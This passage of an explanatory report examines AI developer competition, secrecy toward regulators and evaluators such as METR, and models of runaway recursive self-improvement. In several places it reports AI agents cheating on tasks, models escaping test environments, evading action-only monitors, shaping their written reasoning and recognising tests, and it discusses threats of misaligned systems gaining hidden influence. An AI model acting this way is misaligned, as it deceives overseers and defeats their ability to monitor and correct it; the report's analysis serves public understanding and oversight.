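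On the other hand, OpenAI restarted as soon as it judged its own repairs good enough. In October the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research disclosed they had found several weaknesses in its internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified this. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the cancellation but argued that a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

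### Different results under the same pressure

Anthropic responded differently in August. It argued that its guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Anthropic had similar trouble. A review of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs found three cases in which its models had escaped a test environment, 北京商报 reported. The newspaper also said, without giving a source, that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training. If so, Anthropic also gave up some speed, but with less publicity.

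Finished AI models differ widely in how often they cheat on tasks. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records cheating by AI agents across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's xAI, cheated in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

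All these companies compete for the same customers, so competition alone can't explain such a wide range. Differences between companies can't explain all of it either, because two Google models are 55 percentage points apart. The lowest rate came from OpenAI's first flagship after it cancelled one for going beyond its instructions. The extra work after that cancellation may have helped, but Gray Swan's figures aren't enough to establish this. Cheating is also one of the safety problems that competition may help to fix, because customers tend to notice when an agent has faked its work.

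A good score on tests for cheating is weak evidence of a company's other precautions. OpenAI's newest flagship model had the best score in Gray Swan's tests, but Reuters reports that the company has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades companies on their policies and conduct. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−, while xAI and Meta got a D and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and DeepSeek an F. The institute has published newer editions since, and these grades predate the events of 2026. Even the best grade was mediocre, but the grades, like the cheating rates, differed a great deal between rivals in the same market, so each company had some freedom to choose. The index also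 rewards companies for publishing their policies, so a careful but secretive developer could do badly.

### How much money is at stake

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 in the largest stock-market listing on record. It offered about $81 billion of stock and ended its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Investors who pay that much are betting on very fast growth.

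The companies that supply computing power have committed even more money. By late October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending on data centres, equipment, energy and leases, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes a few unrelated items, and some of the leases run for 30 years. Delaying a model postpones revenue but barely reduces the cost of a data centre.

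Large stakes can also encourage caution. A disaster could destroy most of a company's value, and a company worth $1.75 trillion has much more to lose than a startup. When a company lists its shares, it must also warn investors about its risks. Anthropic disclosed in its filing that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. It has been public for only about two weeks, too short a time to tell whether shareholders will make it more careful or less.

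### The statement against Anthropic

The day before the listing, the Future of Life Institute publicized an open statement condemning Anthropic's "reckless bid for technological dominance". According to the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, several Nobel laureates and Fields medallists, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the rival developer xAI. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the institute, also signed.

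Their main charge was that Anthropic warns the public about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while moving towards it as fast as possible. Tegmark wrote that the company described this work to prospective investors as its "competitive advantage". The institute also listed the February policy change and accused Anthropic of refusing to support a California safety bill until legislators removed key provisions.

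The timing of two events in September lends some support to the charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all" and called for a slower pace. That same month, Anthropic announced that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development under human supervision, as the Associated Press reported in *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026).

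Tegmark takes this as evidence that Anthropic is two-faced. But race models predict much the same conduct from a sincere company, which can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone. A better test of sincerity is whether Anthropic supports binding rules that go against its own interests, which is why the dispute over the California bill matters. Williams and Freund likewise argued that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it has.

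Anthropic justifies staying at the frontier by arguing, in its February policy, that less careful developers would set the pace if it fell behind. Some evidence suggests that being at the frontier gives it influence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and laws in California, New York and the European Union now require such frameworks.

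But the argument works only if Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would take its place, and if its presence doesn't make those companies move faster. The second condition is harder to check. Every strong Claude model gives OpenAI and Google a reason to release something better, and nobody can observe how fast they would have moved without it. Any developer that considers itself the responsible one can also make this argument, and if all of them accept it, none will slow down first. Anthropic has partly addressed this by promising to follow some of its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that its rivals are following them too.

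### Are the United States and China racing?

American officials talk about AI as a race. The White House called its July 2025 strategy *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Anthropic cited a turn towards competitiveness in policy as one reason its old promises no longer worked. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman describe the most capable systems as increasingly vital to national security.

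The picture in China is more mixed. Chinese developers are strong commercial competitors. They make the best open-weight models, which are some months behind the leading American ones, and many American companies use them because they are cheap. The Republican chairs of two US House committees called this a security risk in November 2026, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). But China's main AI plan of 2025, "AI Plus", focused more on spreading AI through industry, science and public services than on being first to build a system far beyond human ability. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival.

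An essay doesn't set government policy, and a government can fear a technology and still rush to build it. There is good evidence that the United States and China compete over AI products and the security advantages of advanced AI, but much weaker evidence that both are knowingly giving up safety to reach the same goal first. American developers may still act as if China were about to overtake them. A lead of some months is enough to absorb an 11-day pause, but might not survive a year-long one.

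### Did competition cause the shortcuts?

Suppose a company tests a model for one week and misses a fault that eight weeks would have revealed. The managers may have known that the longer test was safer and skipped it to beat a rival. They may have believed that a week was enough, or someone may have made a mistake. Each cause leads to the same faulty model but needs a different remedy. Slowing the race would help with the first, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce overconfidence or prevent mistakes such as a badly configured network.

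Records from before the decision would be the best evidence. If staff asked for eight weeks of testing and managers refused because a competitor was about to launch, competition caused the shortcut. Comparing many releases could also help, because competition should make testing shorter when a rival's launch is near and longer when the rival is delayed, even for models of similar ability. A company's response to a known fault is also evidence, since people usually correct a mistake once they find it, but a company under competitive pressure may leave the fault in place because fixing it would take time.

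By these standards, the failed shutdown in September looks like a mistake. Nobody gains an advantage from a safety switch that doesn't work, and OpenAI halted training to fix the problem. Its incomplete monitoring before July is harder to judge. The company says it covered the work it considered most dangerous, which suggests it was optimistic about the rest. But monitoring is expensive, and a company less afraid of falling behind might have paid for more of it.

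The people who spoke to the *Financial Times* attributed OpenAI's shortened tests in 2025 to competition, while OpenAI attributed them to better tools. Running the old, longer tests on the same models would show whether the shorter tests had missed anything important, but not why managers chose them.

Anthropic's policy change has the clearest link to competition because the company named competition as a cause. But it also cited unclear science and unreachable security standards, and it said the situation it was preparing for had not yet arisen. Companies may prefer to blame rivals because that makes a change of policy look forced.

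The same caution applies to good conduct. OpenAI's August and September pauses followed embarrassing incidents, and it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The company may have acted out of concern for safety, or out of fear of lawsuits, regulators or lost customers. To tell these motives apart, outsiders would need to see test schedules, requests for more time and managers' reasons for refusing them, but companies rarely publish any of these.

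## What do AI developers know that outsiders do not?

AI developers know how capable their unreleased models are, how often their safeguards fail and how fast their research is moving. Outsiders learn these things late, if at all. This matters because most protections against a dangerous product depend on somebody noticing the danger, whether that is a customer who buys elsewhere, a regulator who steps in or an employee who raises the alarm. Developers don't fully understand their own models either.

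### Customers and the market for lemons

A customer can see how well a model writes code, but not how thoroughly its developer looked for rare and dangerous faults. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how this kind of ignorance affects a market. The seller of a used car knows whether it is a lemon (a car that keeps breaking down), but the buyer doesn't, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars find that price too low and stop selling, so the average car gets worse and buyers offer even less.

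Safety can disappear from a market in the same way. Suppose half of AI developers are careful and half are careless. A careful model is worth $100 a month to a customer and costs $85 to provide. A careless one is worth only $60, because it may fail badly, and costs $50. If customers could tell them apart, both would sell, and the careful model would create more value ($15 a month compared with $10).

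Customers who can't tell a careful developer's model from a careless developer's will pay no more than the average value, $80. At that price, the careful developer loses $5 on each customer while the careless one makes $30. Once the careful developers leave the market or cut their testing, customers expect every model to come from a careless developer and will pay only $60.

The problem remains even if a larger share of developers start out careful. If 70% are careful, the average value is $88 and a careful developer makes a profit of $3. But any one developer could add $35 to that profit by skipping the extra care, and customers wouldn't notice. The downward pressure on quality is stronger than in Akerlof's example because an AI developer chooses how careful to be, whereas the owner of a used car can't choose its quality.

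Akerlof also discussed remedies, including guarantees, brand names and licences. AI has some of these. Companies that use an agent every day soon learn whether it fakes its work, and public comparisons such as Gray Swan's help them choose. The lemons argument applies best to faults that are too rare for customers to learn about from experience, including catastrophic ones. There is little direct evidence on how much AI customers would pay for safety if they could see it. Even then, they would probably pay too little for precautions that mainly protect strangers.

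Developers could help customers judge their products by publishing more, but by one measure they are publishing less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the makers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators, such as whether they describe their training data. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), found that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

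Part of that fall comes from a harder test. Stanford CRFM's summary page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), says the researchers raised the bar for several indicators and scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. Only seven of the 13 companies submitted their own reports, so the researchers compiled the other six, including Anthropic's, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). A high score shows how much a company discloses, not how careful it is. Still, IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose far more than most do and stay in business, although IBM isn't a frontier developer and has fewer secrets that rivals would want.

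### Governments and unreleased models

When a developer releases a model publicly, customers complain about faults, independent researchers test it, and the developer usually publishes a system card. None of this has to happen when a company uses a model only internally, so governments may know least about the most capable models if companies keep them internal. A regulator can't write rules or prepare for emergencies involving abilities it doesn't know about.

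Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that a developer might keep its best systems to itself and use them to speed up its own research. Outsiders would then learn less and less about the most advanced AI from the products on sale. Apollo worried in particular that a misaligned system with access to the company's code and computers could gain influence there without anyone noticing, or that a small group could use very capable AI to take power before any government knew the AI existed. It recommended that developers apply their safety frameworks to internal models, control who can use them and for what, and share selected information with governments.

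Apollo's paper mostly argued about what might happen, but later evidence supports its premise. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that companies often use new models for AI research before releasing them, and that existing evidence isn't enough to measure how far this automation has gone. In August 2026, Anthropic revealed an unreleased system, Model 2, that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026).

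A government that relies on public releases could misjudge how fast AI is improving as well as how capable it is now. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Including the internal models makes a lasting acceleration look much more likely.

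Developers have begun to give some outsiders access to their internal models and information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that started in February 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access to their most capable internal models and a range of unpublished information. But this kind of disclosure mostly stays private. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly focus on sharing information privately, while progress on public transparency is uneven.

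### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic's Risk Reports give the most detailed view of this gap, because METR could compare the published versions with unpublished evidence. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating scientific research was very low. The model had done so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests that the tests could no longer rule much out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

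METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems with Anthropic's survey of its employees. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so even a unanimous result would have been compatible with a 40% risk. The wording also suggested which answer the company expected. Five employees at first gave a less reassuring answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

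METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but considered the published evidence inadequate. It was reassured partly by its own tests and by months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a key field of research. Outsiders would have no evidence from public use for a model that never left the company. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests having a third party question staff instead, which would also make companies easier to compare.

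In the published version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

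The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out the uncertainty around it. METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned this on 5 November, nearly four months later.

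METR published a second, deeper study the same day. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic had given METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not request or receive direct use of the unreleased models. METR could publish its main conclusions, including its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

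Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz says the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration. METR had negotiated the right to reveal whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

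METR found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes the redactions matter more. Its own staff disagreed about the rate of progress, and other experts might have read the same data differently. Without access to it, they have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words.

Earlier reviews had looked less restricted because METR had seen or used less secret material. METR judged the redactions in a 2025 pilot report justified on balance (METR, 2025). Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review of the February report and the review described in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it redacted neither. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it worked mainly from information Anthropic supplied, including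 scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could edit the summary. Deeper access helped METR understand more, but also meant that it saw more information it couldn't disclose.

Politicians have not obtained the full assessment either. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, asked Anthropic for it. The company declined on 4 December, saying that the redacted material could help other developers move faster. Byrne replied the same day, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), that this might justify withholding the material from publication but not from a committee that would keep it confidential. He set a deadline of 11 December.

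### What rivals hide from each other

Developers hide their methods and progress from competitors, which makes it harder for them to slow down together. Anthropic, for instance, has promised to match its rivals' precautions, but that is hard to do when it can't see their work. Dario Amodei has called evaluators embedded in every frontier company "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments".

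Secrecy also limits what AI companies can learn from one another's safety work. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes that researchers at AI companies read competitors' papers, system cards and risk reports to learn how those competitors monitor and align their models. Sharing the details privately is awkward and legally difficult, and Cotra reports that people who tried to arrange it found it very hard. Companies therefore rely mainly on the public documents, which rarely contain enough detail for another company to copy a technique.

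Sharing more information can make AI development less safe. In some models of AI races, developers take more risks when they learn that a rival is close behind. A company is less likely to cause this by publishing how a safeguard works than by publishing how far ahead it is, although a technical report may reveal both.

### Managers and staff

Employees are often the first to see that a test has failed or that managers have cut a safety check short. Boards, evaluators and governments depend on them to report this, and fewer will if they expect to lose their jobs for it. Managers also know things that staff don't, such as the commercial reasons for a launch date.

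On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

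The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says that talking to METR was part of the job and that the company objected to how Korbak did it. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the communications and the policy. Both sides could be partly right, because a company can enforce a genuine confidentiality rule and still frighten other employees into silence. OpenAI could do this unintentionally, because the effect depends on what those employees believe happened.

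There were earlier disputes of this kind. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* (2024) that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers, one who worked on safety and one who previously had. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of very advanced AI. These are a few cases at one company, and Kokotajlo was a critic of it. They don't show how often AI workers keep quiet, which is hard to measure because people who say nothing leave little record.

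### What developers don't know about their own models

A company can only disclose what it knows. Developers monitor their models partly by reading the working notes that many models write before they answer or act. These notes may include a model's plan to cheat.

Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to monitor it. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. In simulated tests with weak barriers, recent models told to escape got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier models did. The institute concluded that no other method can yet fully replace readable reasoning. Written reasoning that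 shows no sign of misconduct is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than it used to be, although the tests don't show that models routinely hide their plans, because they measure what models can do when told to.

Tests before release have a related weakness. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, passing the test reveals little about its behaviour in real use. Cotra notes that a good score on an alignment benchmark may also mean only that training taught the model to do well on that benchmark.

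Developers can misunderstand their safeguards as well as their models. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for dangerous content, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company then revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. If a regulator had asked about the classifiers during those months, Anthropic would have unknowingly given a wrong answer.

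### When is secrecy safer?

Keeping some information secret protects the public. A full account of how testers got a model to help design a pathogen would also show a terrorist how to do it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as one reason for not publishing everything. Another is that facts about computing power and training are commercially sensitive.

According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the METR redactions by saying that the missing details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up, though he conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder for outsiders to verify. Keeping such details from rivals could also serve safety. If a careful developer's lead gives it time for precautions, helping rivals catch up reduces that time. This is a reasonable argument for hiding a method that speeds up research, but a much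 weaker one for hiding a failed safeguard, which rivals could learn from without building anything faster. A company that chooses its own redactions may also want to avoid embarrassment, and readers can't tell from a blacked-out page which reason applied.

Confidential access avoids much of this conflict because auditors can judge a dangerous method without publishing it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, though Anthropic can require some redactions.

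A trusted auditor could also help with the lemons problem. In the earlier example, a developer that could prove it was careful would earn up to $15 a month from each customer, while a careless one would earn $10. Certification could therefore pay for itself if it cost less than $5 a month per customer. But customers would have to trust the certificate, and they can't easily judge an auditor whose evidence is secret.

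Cotra therefore argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Otherwise a company could hire a friendly evaluator and nobody would know. Scientists outside the industry would also have different incentives from AI company employees, because they could suffer from a disaster but stand to gain much less from rapid progress.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to give it. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would often have to withdraw from an audit.

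METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though companies supply access and free use of their models. It has also publicly contradicted Anthropic, calling the February evidence inadequate and the August report an understatement. These criticisms are some evidence of independence, but Anthropic allowed both to appear. A finding that Anthropic badly wanted to suppress would test METR's independence more, and under the current terms the public might learn only that something had been redacted.

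## When would self-improving AI run away?

Self-improving AI would run away if each improvement made the next one arrive sooner. Nobody yet knows whether that would happen. It depends on how quickly good research ideas run out and on how much adding AI researchers would help without adding computer chips. AI companies keep most of the relevant data private. Weaker self-improvement could still make AI more dangerous by speeding up progress for a while and leaving fewer people who understand the technology.

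### Good's argument and three stages of automation

The computer scientist I. J. Good made the classic argument for runaway self-improvement in 1965. A machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines, could build a machine better than itself. Good wrote that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good assumed the process could repeat, with the first AI building a second, the second a third, and so on. This repeating process is called recursive self-improvement (RSI), whether an AI edits its own files or builds a new system.

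Good's claim that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion was too strong. Each machine may be a better designer than the last and still take longer to build its successor, if the remaining improvements are much harder to find. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on recursive self-improvement, warns that gains over a few generations don't imply lasting acceleration.

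People also use "RSI" for three quite different stages:

- AI helps researchers. It writes code and finds bugs, while people decide what to try and check the results.
- AI does most of the research under human direction. People set the goals and make the major decisions, but agents design and run most of the experiments.
- AI builds its successor unaided.

Leading companies are somewhere between the first two stages. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that even reaching the third wouldn't guarantee an explosion. It distinguishes AI's ability to do the research from "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up without any more people or chips. AI could reach the third stage and then improve more and more slowly. Acceleration could also begin earlier, while people still do some of the work.

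### A model of the loop

Better software gets more out of the same chips. If a developer can train an equally capable model with half the computing power, its software has doubled in quality. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a standard economic model of innovation to study what happens when AI does the research. With A for software quality and E for research effort, the model can be written as

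growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

multiplied by a constant. The top of the fraction is the benefit of effort. λ (lambda) is below 1 if researchers tend to duplicate one another's work. The bottom is the cost of past success, because β (beta) sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

Suppose first that people do all the research and that their effort grows steadily. Software growth also becomes steady, which requires the top and bottom of the fraction to rise at the same rate. Each doubling of effort then brings λ/β doublings of software. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort. When growth is steady, cumulative effort doubles as fast as current effort, so each doubling of cumulative effort also brings r doublings of software.

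If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as good lets twice as many AI researchers run, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is therefore proportional to A^(λ − β). It rises as software improves if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1.

Set β to 1, so that r equals λ. At r = 1.2, each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 87% as long. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 23% longer than the last. The first doubling might take 4.5 months, which is the figure Chan and colleagues use for recent software progress. The later ones would then go as follows:

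| r | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10.3 months | 29 months | 11.4 years |
| 1.0 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
| 1.2 | 2.6 months | 1.3 months | 2.2 years |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as good. At r = 1.2, doubling times shrink so quickly that the model produces infinitely many doublings in about 35 months. At r = 0.7, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

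The table starts from today's pace, but the pace would probably jump once research was fully automated. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. An AI agent uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do a day's worth of research, so those chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier developers employ now. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

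If the jump made progress ten times as fast, ten doublings would take about 14 months even at r = 0.7, which is faster than at r = 1.2 without a jump. So a low r doesn't rule out a dangerous burst of progress, although it means the burst would fade.

The jump could also be small. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from early 2026, starts from an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that human researchers make AI about four times as efficient each year. Automated researchers might increase that gain tenfold or double it, but they might raise it by only 20%, because people may already be finding most of the practical improvements.

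### Is r above 1?

The best available estimates suggest that r is above 1, but they are very uncertain. Chan and colleagues rely on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three areas of AI research and found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% ranges were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the last excludes an r below 1.

Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01) and calculated that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. But a λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, when duplicated work should make it less than twice as fast.

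Chan and colleagues give several reasons why estimates of r could be wrong. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers, which can miss researchers in neighbouring fields whose work also helped. Computing power also grew quickly during the years they studied, so the estimates may credit researchers with gains that depended on more chips. That would make r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better tools for agents, which would make r too low.

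It is also unclear how doubling software quality affects the research workforce. If AI becomes cheaper to run, a company can run more copies of the same researcher. If it becomes cheaper to train, the company can get a more capable researcher. Nobody knows how many ordinary researchers that is worth, and even a huge number of mediocre researchers might never match one genius.

Cunningham and colleagues instead asked whether the loop already sustains itself while people still do part of the work. They assumed that research inputs (people and chips) and software efficiency have both been tripling each year, which gives a return to research of 1. They measured AI's abilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. Making training about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points to the index, so the loop sustains itself only if each point raises research productivity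 by about 1/6.5, or 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of the actual gain is 9%, so the loop isn't yet strong enough to run away, although the gain has been rising. They call the calculation "back-of-the-envelope", and it relies on workers' own reports of how much AI helps them.

### Why growth would stop before infinity

No real process could follow the r = 1.2 model to its end, because software can't become infinitely good on finite hardware. At some point r must fall below 1. Progress is also limited because researchers have to solve some problems in order and a chip can perform only so many operations a second. Economists have tested models of this kind on growth of a few percent a year, which is a weak basis for predicting what would happen if software became twice as good every few weeks. Nobody knows how much software can improve before it reaches these limits, which is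 the important practical question.

Growth could also stop early because AI is better at improving some parts of the process than others. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half the computing power. If AI makes one step 100 times as efficient, training still needs 50.5% of the original computing power, so it becomes only about twice as efficient. Improving that step further achieves almost nothing until someone improves the other one. Some steps are also close to a natural limit. For example, code that already uses chips at 50% of their maximum efficiency can at most double that efficiency.

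Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls. A spurt could still be large if AI is good at improving most of the steps. An outsider might not be able to tell it from the start of an explosion.

### Can more AI researchers make up for too few chips?

A company can copy an AI researcher in seconds, but the copies have to share a limited number of chips to run their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model.

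The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how well one input can replace another. Suppose labour and computing power contribute equally to research, and a company gets ten times as much labour without any more chips. If the two are perfect substitutes, research output rises 5.5-fold. At σ = 1, it rises about 3.2-fold. At σ = 0.5, it rises 1.8-fold, and no amount of labour could more than double it. At σ = 0, extra labour adds nothing because every idea needs a fixed amount of computing power to test.

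Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that a shortage of chips would slow progress but might not prevent an explosion. Better algorithms have so far reduced the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more and more experiments.

That reply works only if experiments don't also have to get bigger. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ in two ways. In their baseline model, labour and computing power were strong substitutes, which would allow an explosion. When they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, their estimate of σ was about zero, so labour alone couldn't produce one. More efficient algorithms don't help much in this second case. They reduce the computing power each experiment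 needs, but they also let the company train a more powerful model, which takes bigger experiments to improve.

Researchers routinely predict the performance of a large model from much smaller ones, and AI might find better ways to do this. But small tests can mislead. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains when developers use a lot of computing power than when they use little, so a small experiment could have made it look unimportant.

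The data don't yet show which of these views is right. Whitfill and Wu had limited information about wages and research computing, and in a later paper with Cunningham they call their findings inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

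A newer model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), examines a similar problem, tasks that only people can do. If research needs every kind of task, making AI cheaper to run soon stops helping unless AI also becomes able to do more kinds of task, because people still have to do the rest. But the model leaves out any shortage of chips for training and experiments, so it can't settle the dispute over computing power.

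### Data, hardware and slow experiments

AI also needs data, and Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the amount of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can get around this by attempting problems and learning from the attempts that succeed, because a computer can check the answers. Much AI research has the same advantage, since an agent can change some code, run it and see whether the result improved.

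Results in biology and many other fields can't be checked that quickly. One researcher in a 2026 interview study noted that validating a new drug in the laboratory can take months or years. CSET suggests that a company could fully automate its AI research and still lack the data its systems need to do much in other industries. In that case, AI might improve very quickly at designing AI while changing little outside the company, which would give governments some time to react. Several participants at CSET's workshop doubted this, because they expected an AI good enough to do AI research to be good at most other things too.

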